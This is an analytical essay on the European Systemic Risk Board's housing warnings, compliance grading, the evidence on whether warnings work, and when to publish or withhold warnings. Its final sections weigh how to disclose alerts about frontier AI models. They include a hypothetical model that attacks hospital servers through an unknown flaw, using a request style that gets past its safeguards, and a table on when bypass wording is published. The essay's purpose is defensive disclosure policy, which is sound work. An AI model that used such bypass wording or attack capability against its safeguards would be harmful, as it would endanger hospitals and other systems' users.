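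In Denmark, however, one ministry decided on both measures. It raised a general capital buffer in steps from 1% to 2.5% but did not tighten mortgage limits. Supervisors in Sweden and Germany also chose not to use some of their powers over mortgages. The political difficulty of a measure may therefore matter more than who has the power to take it. Banks bear the immediate cost of a capital buffer and most households never notice it, whereas a tighter mortgage limit stops some people from buying the homes they want.

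Giving a supervisor the power to set binding limits did help in the two countries that introduced them, because ministers could let somebody else announce the unpopular decision. In Luxembourg, a committee of public authorities asked the financial supervisor to set loan-to-value limits, as Chronicle.lu reported. Austria's supervisor also acted on the advice of a national committee.

### A rejected explanation and an accepted one

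The Dutch coalition agreement ruled out a lower loan-to-value limit because it could make the housing market "less accessible" for first-time buyers. Sweden's supervisor decided against tighter limits because most new borrowers had "sufficient margin to service their loans". The ESRB rejected the Dutch explanation and accepted the Swedish one.

The Dutch had explained why a lower limit would be unpopular, but not why the financial system would be safe without it. They supplied no analysis showing that the existing limit was low enough. Their own central bank had recently found banks and households particularly vulnerable to a fall in house prices. In discussions of the draft grade with the assessors, Dutch officials stressed that affordability was a government priority but did not dispute the conclusions about financial stability.

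Their concern about first-time buyers was still serious, since buyers need more savings under a lower limit. But easier credit also raises house prices, as the Dutch central bank, DNB, found in a study of the Netherlands. First-time buyers as a group may therefore gain less from a generous limit than each of them expects.

Sweden had evidence about the risk itself. Its supervisor had surveyed new mortgages in August, September and October 2022 and tested what would happen if borrowers' costs rose. Roughly 5% of new borrowers might be unable to cover their expenses towards the end of 2023, and almost 14% if the economy did much worse. Sweden's request was also easier to answer, because the ESRB had asked it to tighten its limits only if monitoring showed that borrowers were in danger, whereas it had asked the Netherlands to lower its limit unconditionally.

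I would not call the Swedish figures reassuring, though.

The share of single borrowers who would run short of money if they lost their income had tripled in a year. The ESRB made a judgement call in accepting Sweden's explanation for setting no new limits. Oddly, this raised Sweden's score on the request from 0.5 (partially compliant) in the previous round to the full 1.

### How Denmark and the Netherlands got their overall grades

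Denmark at first left several parts of its reply blank. It blamed the caretaker government that followed an election on 1 November 2022, the day after the deadline. It later explained that house prices were falling and that it had introduced several mortgage rules between 2014 and 2018.

The assessors rejected both reasons, replying that prices had fallen only after the assessment period and that the older rules were already in place when the ESRB found them inadequate in 2019. The second point is convincing. Danish households still owed 241% of their yearly income in 2021, the highest figure in Europe, and interest-only loans made up 47% of outstanding mortgage debt.

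Denmark scores about 0.64 on the published weights, just below the 0.65 needed for "largely compliant". It lost about 0.06 for replying late, so the same policies reported on time would have earned the better grade.

The Netherlands shows the opposite problem. Its overall grade rose from partially to largely compliant between the 2022 and 2023 reports, although it had still not lowered its loan-to-value limit. The grade rose mainly because the assessors graded its wider reforms for the first time and gave them full marks. The Dutch score was then about 0.71, even though the government had refused one of the three requests and failed to justify the refusal.

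The six countries' grades changed as follows:

| Country | Published in 2022 | Published in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Denmark | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Finland | Partially compliant | Fully compliant |
| Luxembourg | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |
| Netherlands | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
| Sweden | Largely compliant | Fully compliant |

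Neither better policy grades nor better compliance necessarily meant a safer housing market. When the ESRB published the 2022 grades, it also said that vulnerabilities had persisted in five of the six countries despite recent measures. Luxembourg, the only one with a top grade at the time, was among the five.

### Germany's missing data and Austria's new limits

Germany explained that it had not set a loan-to-value limit because lending was already becoming more cautious. According to data from a credit broker, the average loan-to-value ratio on new mortgages fell from 83% in 2019 to 73% in the second half of 2022. In January 2022, the supervisor had also publicly urged banks to lend carefully.

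The ESRB accepted this, although the assessors knew that one broker's customers might not represent the whole market. They also thought that a limit would be prudent, that it would probably do little harm because most loans were already well below any likely cap, and that public appeals would probably work less well. These are fairly good arguments for setting a limit.

Germany had a weaker case for not limiting repayments relative to income. A survey suggested that repayments were taking a growing share of borrowers' incomes in 2022, but banks had used inconsistent definitions. The authorities argued that the evidence was not clear enough to act on, and the assessors called this "prudent and reasonable".

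The assessors had rejected the Netherlands' justification for inaction partly because the country supplied no analysis, yet they accepted Germany's partly because German data were poor. Everyone on the 2024 assessment team had also served on the 2023 team, so a change of assessors does not explain the difference. Germany did plan to improve its data, and its central bank received the first results of a new mortgage survey in May 2023. But if poor data can excuse inaction, a government that dislikes mortgage limits has less reason to collect good data quickly.

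Germany did act on bank capital, introducing a general buffer of 0.75% and a further 2% buffer for housing loans. The supervisor designed the housing buffer to cover losses from a 30% fall in house prices combined with a sharp rise in unemployment.

Austria did almost the reverse. From August 2022 it limited most mortgages to 90% of the property's value, repayments to 40% of the borrower's income and loan terms to 35 years. Banks could exceed these limits on up to 20% of their lending, and faced fines if they went further. Austria did not introduce a capital measure for housing loans, because it considered the new mortgage limits effective enough and had already raised other buffers. The ESRB accepted this explanation too.

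### Time from warning to binding limits

The next table shows the time from the month the ESRB adopted a country's first housing warning to the month binding mortgage limits took effect.

| Country | First warning | Binding limits | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | June 2019 | January 2022 | 2 years 7 months |
| Czech Republic | June 2019 | April 2022 | 2 years 10 months |
| Bulgaria | December 2021 | October 2024 | 2 years 10 months |
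| Croatia | December 2021 | July 2025 | 3 years 7 months |
| Luxembourg | September 2016 | January 2021 | 4 years 4 months |
| Austria | September 2016 | August 2022 | 5 years 11 months |

The four fastest countries received only a warning. The ESRB sends recommendations to countries that have already failed to do enough, so this does not mean that recommendations slow governments down.

Luxembourg's limits took effect about a year and a half after its recommendation. Austria's took effect after eight months, though the country had previously gone more than five years without binding limits. The recommendations' effect may be smaller than this timing suggests, because there were other pressures to adopt limits. Luxembourg's government had already proposed the necessary law when the recommendation arrived, according to Delano. IMF staff had also advised Austria to make its limits binding.

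The ESRB's housing warnings concern dangers that could materialise within about five years, and Austria took longer than that to impose lending limits. By the time the limits came in August 2022, interest rates were rising, the boom was nearly over, and most of the risky loans had already been made.

Capital measures were not always faster. The Dutch minimum risk weight came more than five years after the first warning, and Germany's general buffer took effect after about three and a half.

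### What happened after the grades

Germany had until 30 June 2025 to report on the ESRB's remaining request, for a law allowing mortgage limits based on income. The Unassuming Economist's *Housing Market in Germany* shows that the IMF had also urged Germany to adopt such limits, and Germany's Financial Stability Committee had wanted them before the 2017 law. Germany does not appear to have adopted them. The ESRB's annual report for the year to March 2026 mentions no new German mortgage limits, and the ESRB has not published an assessment of Germany's reply.

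Germany has also partly relaxed its capital measures. In May 2025 it halved the housing buffer to 1% because the market had stabilised. The ESRB did not object, and recommended that other countries apply the lower rate to their own banks' German housing loans. Lowering a buffer after a boom can be sensible, but in July 2025 Tuomas Peltonen, deputy head of the ESRB's Secretariat, told the European Parliament that cyclical housing risks were building up again.

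Austria's binding rules expired on 30 June 2025. In a parliamentary debate the following January (Austrian Parliament, 2026), one speaker argued that the rules had come rather late and ended too late, and wanted supervisors to pay more attention to the real economy. Another speaker defended the rules and recalled that banks had reacted to the earlier voluntary limits by saying, "What do we care about a recommendation?"

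Austria has returned to voluntary limits. The supervisor, the FMA, kept the same limits for property value, income and loan length in a circular that "does not constitute a legal regulation". The circular may have more force than the advice banks ignored before 2022, because the FMA presents it as its interpretation of binding rules on how banks manage risk. Belgium's experience suggests that voluntary limits can work if the supervisor checks what banks do and demands explanations.

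Austria also introduced a 1% capital buffer in July 2025, but it covers loans to construction and property companies, not household mortgages. In 2024 the ESRB had accepted Austria's decision not to raise capital against housing loans, partly because the binding limits were working. Those limits stopped being binding a year later, which the ESRB recorded in its annual report without criticism. Austria's latest published grade is still "fully compliant", and neither Austria nor Germany is on the ESRB's list of compliance assessments expected in 2026.

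## Whether public warnings change policy or markets

Several governments tightened their mortgage rules after an ESRB warning, but some of them would probably have done so anyway. A warning can make the financial system safer only if the right people notice it, it changes what they believe, they make different decisions as a result, and those decisions reduce the risk. Even if each of these four steps had a 70% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, all four would succeed only about 24% of the time.

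Researchers have fairly good evidence that official warnings can change beliefs and that tighter rules can reduce risk. They know much less about whether warnings lead authorities to tighten the rules, which is the step that matters most for the ESRB. No study or audit appears to have measured the causal effect of the ESRB's warnings. Most of the evidence comes from central banks, which are better known and more powerful than the ESRB.

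### Who notices

The ESRB has little trouble reaching officials, because many of them sit on its board. When it published a general warning about the financial system in September 2022, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, posted a notice the same day, titled *ESRB warns about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system* (2022). In July 2026 the ESRB published another warning, about cyberattacks that use the most capable AI models. The EU's three financial agencies responded that day, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). They had time to prepare because their heads are voting members of the board, which had adopted the warning 12 days earlier.

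The public is harder to reach. *What should we say, when we talk about financial stability* (Jansen, 2025) cites a survey, taken while inflation was low, in which more than a quarter of Dutch households were comfortable knowing little about monetary policy. Jansen expects financial stability to be even harder to explain, because it has no single target or instrument. This is a problem if the ESRB is counting on voters to put pressure on the finance minister, but it matters little if only the ministry needs to read the warning.

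### Whether warnings change beliefs

The cleanest evidence comes from a randomized experiment reported in *Toothless tiger with claws* (Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl, 2021). People who received a central bank's warning thought a financial crisis was more likely and wanted to hold fewer risky assets than people who did not receive it. Because the warning was assigned at random, it must have caused these differences. But the experiment showed people the warning directly, and Jansen notes that central bank messages about inflation change expectations less reliably outside experiments than in them.

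Evidence from real markets is more mixed. In *Central bank communication on financial stability*, Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2011) collected more than 1,000 financial stability reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks between 1996 and 2009. They used software to score how optimistic each one was. They then estimated how each country's financial stocks would have moved without the message, based on world markets and the country's recent trend, and compared this estimate with the stocks' actual movement.

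On average, stocks moved 0.27% in the direction of a report's tone on the day of its release, and up to 1.6% over the next ten weeks. Almost all the lasting effect came from optimistic reports, after which stocks gained about 3%. Four trading days after a pessimistic report, stocks were down about 0.7% on average and had fallen in roughly 61% of cases. The average fall was never statistically significant and had disappeared after 20 trading days. In the journal version, *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability*, Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2014) also found no effect on returns from pessimistic reports.

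An ESRB warning is pessimistic by definition, so the strongest result in this research does not apply to it. Speeches are perhaps a closer comparison than reports, because central banks publish reports on a fixed schedule, while the ESRB issues warnings when it sees a need. Speeches moved markets by about 1.9% over 25 trading days during the 2007–2010 crisis, but the effect came from optimistic speeches. Central banks seem to have been better at calming investors than at alarming them, possibly because investors already knew the bad news.

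A warning can succeed without moving markets. The ESRB wants authorities to act, and a warning that made everyone sell bank shares could cause the trouble it was meant to prevent. First reactions can also mislead. *On Becoming an O-SII (“Other Systemically Important Institution”)* examines how investors responded when the EU's banking agency published a list of systemically important banks. The listed banks' share prices fell at first, especially for banks that supervisors had selected using their own judgement. Investors changed their minds within days, apparently because they expected governments to rescue banks on the list.

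### Whether beliefs change decisions

*Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports* (Correa, Garud and colleagues, 2021) used a dictionary of positive and negative words specific to financial stability to track the tone of reports in 30 countries from 2005 to 2017. It found that a more negative tone helped predict banking crises. This suggests that central banks can see trouble coming, but it does not show that anyone acted on the reports. If the reports had reliably led to effective action, the link between negative reports and later crises should have been weaker.

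The effect of a warning seems to depend on who can act on it. In *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications*, Londono, Claessens and Correa (2021) studied 24 central banks and found that communication did more to prevent financial conditions from worsening when the central bank belonged to a financial stability committee with other agencies. This may be because the other committee members control some of the policy tools.

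Many of these committees are weak, however. Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang studied 58 countries and found that 41 had a committee, but only two of the committees could set policy directly and 11 could issue "comply or explain" requests, according to Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability*. Their paper *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (2020) found that countries were more likely to use the countercyclical capital buffer, which authorities should raise in a boom, if their committee had stronger governance and fewer member agencies. The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), defines a strong committee as one with tools and a voting process. It reports that countries were even more likely to raise the buffer where the committee or the finance ministry could set it directly.

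This is moderately encouraging for the ESRB. Only two committees had direct powers, so some of the strong ones probably relied on "comply or explain", which is close to what the ESRB does. But countries that worry about booms may be more likely both to create a strong committee and to raise the buffer, so the committee's effect may be smaller than the comparison suggests. A national committee also deals with only a few agencies, while the ESRB has to persuade 27 governments.

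Schoenauer and Kuntz (2026) studied something closer to a warning. In October 2018 a network of central banks and supervisors declared that climate risks are financial risks, without requiring banks to do anything. Large and private German banks then raised their risk weights on loans to carbon-intensive firms, which usually means holding more capital. Savings banks and cooperative banks lent more to such firms and did not change their risk assessments, so some of the risk may have moved to them. The declaration's effect is also hard to separate from that of other events that were changing expectations about climate policy at the time.

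### Why counting new measures proves little

The ESRB warns countries when their risks are high and their policies look too weak. Local officials in those countries are also the most likely to be worried already. Belgium, for example, was planning new capital requirements before it received its warning in 2016.

The effect of the AI warning is also hard to isolate. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) mentions that the ECB had already asked large banks for action plans by 31 October, so counting those plans as a response to the warning would credit it with an earlier decision.

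Suppose the ESRB warns ten countries about their housing markets, and eight of them tighten mortgage limits within two years. Another 20 countries receive no warning, and six of them also tighten their limits. But most of those 20 never had a housing boom. Only five have house prices and household debts like those of the warned countries, and three of those five tighten their limits.

| What the warned countries (80% tightened) are compared with | Share that tightened | Apparent effect of a warning |
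|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 80 percentage points |
| All 20 unwarned countries | 30% | 50 percentage points |
| The five similar unwarned countries | 60% | 20 percentage points |

On the last estimate, the warnings caused two of the eight countries to act, and the other six would have acted anyway. This is the fairest of the three comparisons, but its result depends heavily on each of the five similar countries. If one more of them had tightened, the estimated effect would be zero, and if one fewer had, it would be 40 points.

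The similar countries may also differ in ways that are hard to measure. The ESRB did not warn Estonia or Slovakia in 2016 because it trusted their existing safeguards. Authorities in such countries may be unusually willing to act, which would make warnings look less effective than they are. Officials in unwarned countries may also read their neighbours' warnings and tighten their own rules to avoid getting one. The comparison would miss this effect of the warnings.

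Judging warnings by whether the housing market calmed down is just as risky. Booms usually end, so countries the ESRB warns near the peak will often look safer a few years later whatever their governments do.

Researchers at the ESRB faced a similar problem when they studied bans on short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. Regulators tend to protect the most fragile banks, so in a simple comparison the bans would appear to cause weaknesses the banks already had. According to Finadium, the researchers matched banks covered by a ban with others of similar size and riskiness. They also used regulators' behaviour in 2008 to help isolate the effect of the 2011 bans. Even after these adjustments, bans were associated with a higher probability of default and steeper falls in share prices, perhaps because investors took a ban as a sign that regulators were worried. A similar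 study of the housing warnings would be useful, although its results would be rough because only 18 countries were warned.

### Whether the decisions lower risk

The evidence on mortgage limits and capital rules is better than that on short-selling bans, which suggest that not every official measure helps. Koetter, Noth and Woebbeking (2025) used data on individual home loans in ten European countries between 2009 and 2022. After authorities tightened the rules, new loans were on average 11.5 percentage points smaller as a share of the property's value than in the four months before. For a €300,000 flat, that is €34,500 less debt. Total risk may fall by less than this, because people can borrow in other ways, as some Finns did through housing companies.

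In *The transmission of macroprudential policy in the tails*, Fernández-Gallardo, Lloyd and Manuel found that tighter macroprudential policy in advanced European economies had almost no effect on typical economic growth, but made the worst growth outcomes considerably milder and the best ones somewhat less good. That is roughly what such policy is meant to do, so in an ordinary year a country that heeded a warning may look much the same as one that ignored it.

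### The general warning of September 2022

The ESRB adopted its first general warning on 22 September 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine, energy prices and inflation were high, and central banks were raising interest rates. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 22 September 2022* (2022) stated that "tail-risk scenarios", meaning unlikely but very damaging events, had become more probable since the start of the year and could happen at the same time. It named three severe risks. Christine Lagarde, who chairs the ESRB, reviewed them 14 months later in *The European Systemic Risk Board's first general warning one year on* (Lagarde, 2023), which is the source for the right-hand column.

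| Severe risk | What had happened by November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Households and companies struggle with their debts | Inflation squeezed household incomes, but employment held up |
| Asset prices fall sharply, causing losses and cash shortages | Partly happened: a crisis in British government bonds, failures of US regional banks and swings in the price of US government bonds |
| A weak economy damages banks' loans and profits | EU banks were more profitable than at any time in the past decade and had few bad loans |

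So the worst case did not happen, and the clearest examples of the second risk were outside the EU. The ESRB deserves some credit for the British case because it adopted the warning before the crisis began, although it published the warning only afterwards.

The ESRB asked authorities and financial firms to "continue to prepare" and to preserve or strengthen their ability to absorb losses. Compliance is difficult to check because an authority that left its capital buffers unchanged could say it was preserving them.

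The message was not new to its addressees either, since the ESRB had voiced similar concerns in March and June. On 12 September the EU's three financial agencies advised firms and supervisors to prepare for a worsening economy, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Supervisory Authorities advise finance sector to prepare for challenges ahead* (2022). The ESRB also noted in the warning that some national authorities had already tightened their policies and others were considering it. EU rules normally give banks up to a year to meet a higher countercyclical buffer, so an increase that took effect in spring 2023 may well have been decided before the warning. The ESRB addressed the warning to supervisors in every member state, so there is no unwarned EU country to compare with.

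Market movements don't show whether the warning had an effect either. The ESRB published it on 29 September, one day after the Bank of England's emergency rescue, according to Naked Capitalism's *European Systemic Risk Board Issues First Ever “General Warning”* (2022), so any price movement that day could easily have been a reaction to events in London. There was no obvious panic in the following months. Verena Ross, who chairs the EU's securities agency, said markets had been "remarkably stable" in the second half of 2022 despite the volatile environment, according to Investment Executive's *Investors’ risks are high and rising, ESMA warns*. The warning may have helped by encouraging firms to prepare, or it may have made no difference.

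Lagarde conceded that the warning's exact effect was hard to pinpoint but concluded that it had "proved impactful". She argued that it had helped policymakers push through reforms and might also have discouraged hasty decisions and attempts to weaken legislation. These effects are plausible, and preventing a bad decision is an achievement that would not appear in a count of new measures. But she was judging her own organisation's warning, and she did not name any authority that had changed course because of it.

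### How to judge a warning when no crisis follows

The ESRB had warned only that severe events were more likely, so one calm year is weak evidence against it. Suppose a crisis normally occurs in 5% of years. A skilled forecaster warns only when the chance has risen to 15%, while an alarmist warns at random, so a crisis follows only 5% of the alarmist's warnings. Someone who initially thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be either should lower the chance of skill from 50% to about 47% after one warning with no crisis, and to about 25% after ten in a row. The ESRB has published only two warnings about the whole EU financial system, which is far too few to judge it this way.

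The calculation also assumes that nobody acts on the warnings. If people do act and prevent crises, a skilled forecaster will look more like an alarmist. Any forecaster can use this defence when a predicted crisis doesn't happen, so it helps to check why it didn't. In 2023, Lagarde attributed the low level of bad loans to stable employment, which a warning to financial supervisors could hardly have caused. Bad loans probably stayed low because of luck more than the ESRB's influence.

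A warning can be good advice even if no crisis follows. Suppose a higher capital buffer costs the economy €1 billion a year and would save €10 billion if a crisis came. The buffer is worth having whenever the yearly chance of a crisis is above 10%. A warning that correctly raises the estimate from 5% to 15% should change the decision, even though there is still an 85% chance of no crisis that year. Repeated false alarms may also gradually lead officials to stop taking warnings seriously, and that harm is harder to estimate.

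The ESRB could make its warnings easier to judge by giving each one a rough probability and an expiry date. The 2022 warning had neither. In 2023 the ESRB still considered risks to financial stability "severe", as Reuters reported, and in March 2026 it gave the same rating to the risk of a sharp fall in markets. If a warning never expires, any later crisis can seem to prove it right. The 2026 AI warning is a slight improvement, because the ESRB promised to reassess the risk every quarter.

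An evaluation should also count the crises that came without a warning, because an organisation judged only by its false alarms has good reason to keep quiet. The ESRB's *Warnings* page lists nothing before 2016, so the ESRB seems to have published no warning during the euro area's debt crisis, which was at its worst in the organisation's first two years. It may have sent some in confidence.

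## Publishing a warning or keeping it confidential

The ESRB warned governments in confidence during the debt crisis. Constâncio, Ingves and Sapir (2013) disclosed in *Contribution to the Review of the ESRB* that it had written to heads of state and finance ministers in July and September 2011. The second letter pointed to the systemic nature of the crisis, which was already well known by then. The ESRB does not appear to have published either letter, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were clear or useful.

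Official counts leave these letters out. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2014) cites the 2013 report but says in a footnote that it will not discuss confidential warnings, "if any". The ESRB's 2024 review counts four warnings, all public (three rounds on housing and the general warning of 2022).

### How the ESRB decides

Under Article 18 of its founding law, the ESRB's General Board decides case by case whether to publish a warning or recommendation, which otherwise stays confidential. Publication requires two-thirds of the votes cast, more than adopting a warning does, so 13 of the 37 voting members can block it.

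The board also needs more members present to publish a warning than to adopt one. If too few attend an ordinary meeting, the chair can call an extraordinary one, where 13 members are enough to adopt a warning. A vote on publication always requires at least 25.

The ESRB must inform the Council before voting on whether to publish a warning. The Council cannot veto publication, but the notice gives ministers time to prepare a response. It also gives them time to lobby their central bank governors, although the law forbids this. According to the European Commission, informing the Council sometimes caused delays. Constâncio and colleagues wanted lawmakers to review the requirement, but the 2019 amendment left it unchanged.

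The ESRB must also tell the addressees before it publishes, and they have the right to publish a reply. On 10 July, for example, the head of the ESRB's Secretariat sent the *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019) to the Dutch finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, with a covering letter marked "ECB-CONFIDENTIAL". He told Hoekstra that the ESRB would publish the recommendation, which was about Dutch housing, and invited him to send his views by 9 September. The ESRB published it two weeks after that date, so the confidentiality gave Hoekstra time to prepare but did not spare him public criticism.

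### From adoption to publication

The ESRB's list of warnings gives the dates for each round.

| Message | Adopted | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight housing warnings | 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | 67 |
| Five housing warnings, alongside six recommendations | 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | 88 |
| Five housing warnings | 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | 71 |
| General warning | 22 September 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 7 |
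| Warning on AI and cyberattacks | 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 12 |

The housing messages took longest because the ESRB gave each government time to respond and then published the replies with the warnings, so readers could compare the two. The delay did little harm, since the ESRB was looking about five years ahead. *European Systemic Risk Board Issues Eight Warnings* (2016) also reported that the ESRB had found no direct near-term risk from housing to the warned countries' banks.

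The two general warnings came out much faster. They criticised no particular government, so the Board had less need to wait for replies, and the risks were more urgent. Even so, the crisis in British government bonds began in the week between the 2022 warning's adoption and its publication.

In 2026 the ESRB publicly described a risk five days before it published the related warning. Its *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026), published on 2 July, describes cyber risk as severe and mentions the most capable AI models, but does not mention the warning the board had adopted at that meeting.

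This order avoids a problem that the European Commission had noticed in the ESRB's colour codes. If the ESRB confidentially warns that a risk has risen, changing the public colour to match would reveal the warning, but leaving it unchanged would mislead the public. One solution is to publish the level of risk and keep only the details confidential.

### What the European Parliament learns

The European Parliament, among other bodies, receives even the ESRB's confidential warnings, but the ESRB can require a confidentiality agreement first. At least twice a year, the ESRB's chair also holds confidential talks behind closed doors with the chair and vice-chairs of the Parliament's economic committee.

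A few members of the Parliament may therefore know about a confidential warning, but they cannot use it to embarrass a minister. The ESRB's rules on access to documents also protect these warnings from requests by journalists and the public.

### The case for publishing

One reason to publish is that public criticism makes it harder for a government to do nothing. The ESRB itself writes that disclosure "can help foster compliance". After the 2016 warnings, members of the Dutch parliament could question their finance minister about the one on Dutch housing. He had to defend his policy but announced no new measures. By 2019 the government had also rejected advice from the country's own financial stability committee to lower the loan-to-value limit to 90%, according to the ESRB's letter to Hoekstra. The ESRB's 2024 review acknowledges that few Europeans know the organisation, and voters who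 do hear of a warning may side with a minister who refuses to make mortgages harder to get. Any pressure probably comes mostly from parliaments, financial journalists and other officials.

The 2024 review by four senior ESRB members argues that authorities also act early to avoid public criticism. This is plausible, but it is hard to check because a government that acts for this reason never receives the warning.

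Publishing also lets people protect themselves. In its AI warning, the ESRB called for a coordinated response from AI companies, software makers, security firms and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, none of whom would have seen a private letter to finance ministers. But some people protect themselves in ways that harm others, for example by selling assets in a hurry and driving prices down. The 2024 review suggests that the financial system as a whole could also take on more risk if investors know where the weak points are. The review presents this as an advantage because the risk would move to those who can bear it, but it is an advantage only if the assessment is right.

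Finally, outsiders can judge the ESRB only on warnings they can read. One objection to publication is that an organisation may write vaguely if it expects to be judged, so that nobody can prove it wrong. Publishing confidential warnings after a delay, perhaps two or three years, would let outsiders judge them without causing alarm when they are issued. The 2011 letters, now 15 years old, would be a good place to start.

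### The case for secrecy

The main fear is that publishing a warning will cause the crisis it describes. A bank makes loans that last for years, but many of its depositors can withdraw their money at any time. If enough of them do so at once, even a sound bank may have to sell its loans at a loss and fail. A mistaken warning about a bank could therefore come true. According to the European Commission, this concern is why the ESRB's procedures allow for confidentiality.

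There is little sign that the ESRB's public warnings have caused panic. Markets did not obviously panic after the general warning of 2022, although EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning* shows that some people were nervous beforehand. Studies of central banks' pessimistic reports also found no lasting fall in bank shares on average. But this evidence is mostly about general messages. The ESRB also chooses what to publish, presumably with panic in mind, so the calm response to its public warnings doesn't show that it would have been safe to publish the confidential ones.

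Keeping a warning confidential also carries risks, because a warning sent to several institutions can leak, and investors may then assume that officials are hiding something worse. The ESRB worried about this early on. Constâncio and colleagues reported that it had not asked the Council to declare an emergency, partly because it feared markets would become more volatile if investors found out.

Another argument for confidentiality is that supervisors will share less data with the ESRB if it may use the data to criticise them publicly. Supervisors were reluctant at first. The ESRB always got the data it requested, but often after long delays. Constâncio and colleagues found that the resistance came from policymakers at the EU's financial agencies rather than their technical staff, even though experts who handled the data signed confidentiality declarations and used encrypted files. But the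 ESRB had not yet published any warnings, so public warnings cannot have caused the reluctance. The law also bars the ESRB from revealing confidential information that would identify a firm. Supervisors may still fear publicity, but a firm duty to hand over data would probably help more than a promise of secrecy.

The last argument for confidentiality is that officials can be blunter in private. A warner who fears causing panic may soften the message or send none. During the debt crisis, the ESRB decided against further warnings, especially public ones, partly to avoid adding to market uncertainty. GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope* describes how the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, have presented unlikely but very damaging scenarios to senior officials behind closed doors.

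A blunt warning is of little use if the recipient can quietly ignore it. The heads of state who received the ESRB's 2011 letters, for example, did not have to answer them. Denmark has a partial remedy. The Systemic Risk Council's *About warnings* explains that an authority that receives a targeted warning from this national council must report what it has done in response, even if the warning is confidential. In that case, the report stays confidential too.

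### A housing boom and a failing bank

Suppose a country has a housing boom with a 20% chance of ending in a crash that would cost €50 billion. The expected loss is €10 billion, and tighter mortgage rules would halve it. If the warning is confidential, there is a 30% chance that the government will tighten the rules. Publishing it raises the chance to 50% but unsettles investors, which costs the economy €0.2 billion.

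Suppose a bank is days away from failing. A disorderly failure would cost €10 billion, but a quick sale to a stronger bank would cost €1 billion. If the warning stays confidential, officials have a 60% chance of arranging the sale over the weekend. If it is public, depositors empty their accounts online before a buyer can check the books, and the chance falls to 10%.

| | Housing boom | Failing bank |
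|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without action | €10 billion | €10 billion |
| Expected loss with action | €5 billion | €1 billion |
| Chance of action if confidential | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of action if public | 50% | 10% |
| Extra cost of publicity | €0.2 billion | – |
| Total expected loss if confidential | €8.5 billion | €4.6 billion |
| Total expected loss if public | €7.7 billion | €9.1 billion |

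Publishing saves €0.8 billion in the first case and costs €4.5 billion in the second. All these figures are invented, but the result for housing doesn't depend on publicity being very persuasive, because publishing is worthwhile there as long as it raises the chance of action by more than four percentage points.

The cases differ mainly in who can move faster. Homeowners cannot all sell their houses quickly, so the government has time to act after a public warning, whereas depositors can withdraw their money before officials are ready to respond. Secrecy also has a downside for depositors, since those with more in the bank than deposit insurance covers might reasonably feel that officials should have told them. But the reason for secrecy lasts only until the bank's sale is complete or has failed, and officials can then publish the warning.

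### Dangerous facts and embarrassing facts about AI models

The fear of a run is a poor reason to keep an alert about an AI model secret. Depositors weaken a bank when they leave it, but a model does not become more dangerous when customers stop using it. A better reason for secrecy is that the alert could teach someone how to misuse the model.

| Fact | Could it help an attacker? | When to publish |
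|---|---|---|
| The model can break into well-protected systems without expert help | Slightly | Immediately |
| The company released the model before finishing its safety tests | Hardly | Immediately |
| The model's safeguards are weaker than the company claimed | Somewhat | Immediately, in general terms |
| The wording that gets past the safeguards | Yes | After the company has fixed the problem |
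| An unpatched software flaw that the model found | Yes | After users have had time to install a patch |
| A weakness in how the company protects its model from theft | Yes | After the company has fixed it |
| Working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen | Yes | Never |

Authorities already publish the kind of fact in the first row. In May 2026, the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority stated that the most capable AI models could exceed a skilled practitioner's cyber abilities while working faster and at lower cost. According to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Bank's governor had already named Anthropic's Mythos as a source of major cybersecurity risks. The ESRB's June warning describes what such models can do but doesn't name a model or a company.

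Criminals do learn from such statements that the models are worth trying. But if a model is already on sale, they can find this out for themselves, while a hospital or small bank may not have the staff to do so. If the company has not released the model, naming it deserves more thought, because thieves would then know what to steal.

The second row concerns only the company's reputation. Bad publicity may drive away customers and lower its share price, but that doesn't justify secrecy if the facts are correct. The company should see the facts first so that it can point out mistakes, and it should be free to publish a reply, as governments can under Article 18. A few days would usually be enough, rather than the two months that finance ministers had.

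The third row is harder to decide, because publishing the same fact would both embarrass the company and encourage attackers to keep trying. The exact failure rate for each type of request would help attackers choose which to use. A general statement that the safeguards often fail would help them much less and still give customers the information they need.

Companies may object that they will share fewer test results if experts can publish embarrassing findings. This problem is more serious than it was for the ESRB, which gets most of its data from public authorities. An expert panel that depends on voluntary disclosure may have to accept more secrecy than is good for the public. The objection is much weaker if the law requires companies to provide the information.

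### A public notice with a confidential annex

Experts can split the facts between two documents written at the same time, a short notice for everyone and an annex for the few people who can fix the problem.

Suppose the experts find that a popular AI model can take over a common type of hospital server in under an hour. The model exploits a flaw that the server's maker does not know about, and a particular style of request gets past the model's safeguards. The public notice would name the model, say that it can attack widely used server software without expert help, and state how confident the experts are. It would advise organisations to limit remote access and install updates promptly. It would also disclose that an annex exists, who has received it and when the experts will review its confidentiality. The annex would describe the flaw and the style of request, and include the test records.

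The notice should not mention hospitals or the type of server until a patch is available. Publishing such a hint used to be fairly safe, because human experts took days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. According to the ESRB, the most capable models can now do it in minutes or hours. If even a vague notice would point attackers to the flaw, the experts should delay the notice for a few days while the maker works on an emergency fix.

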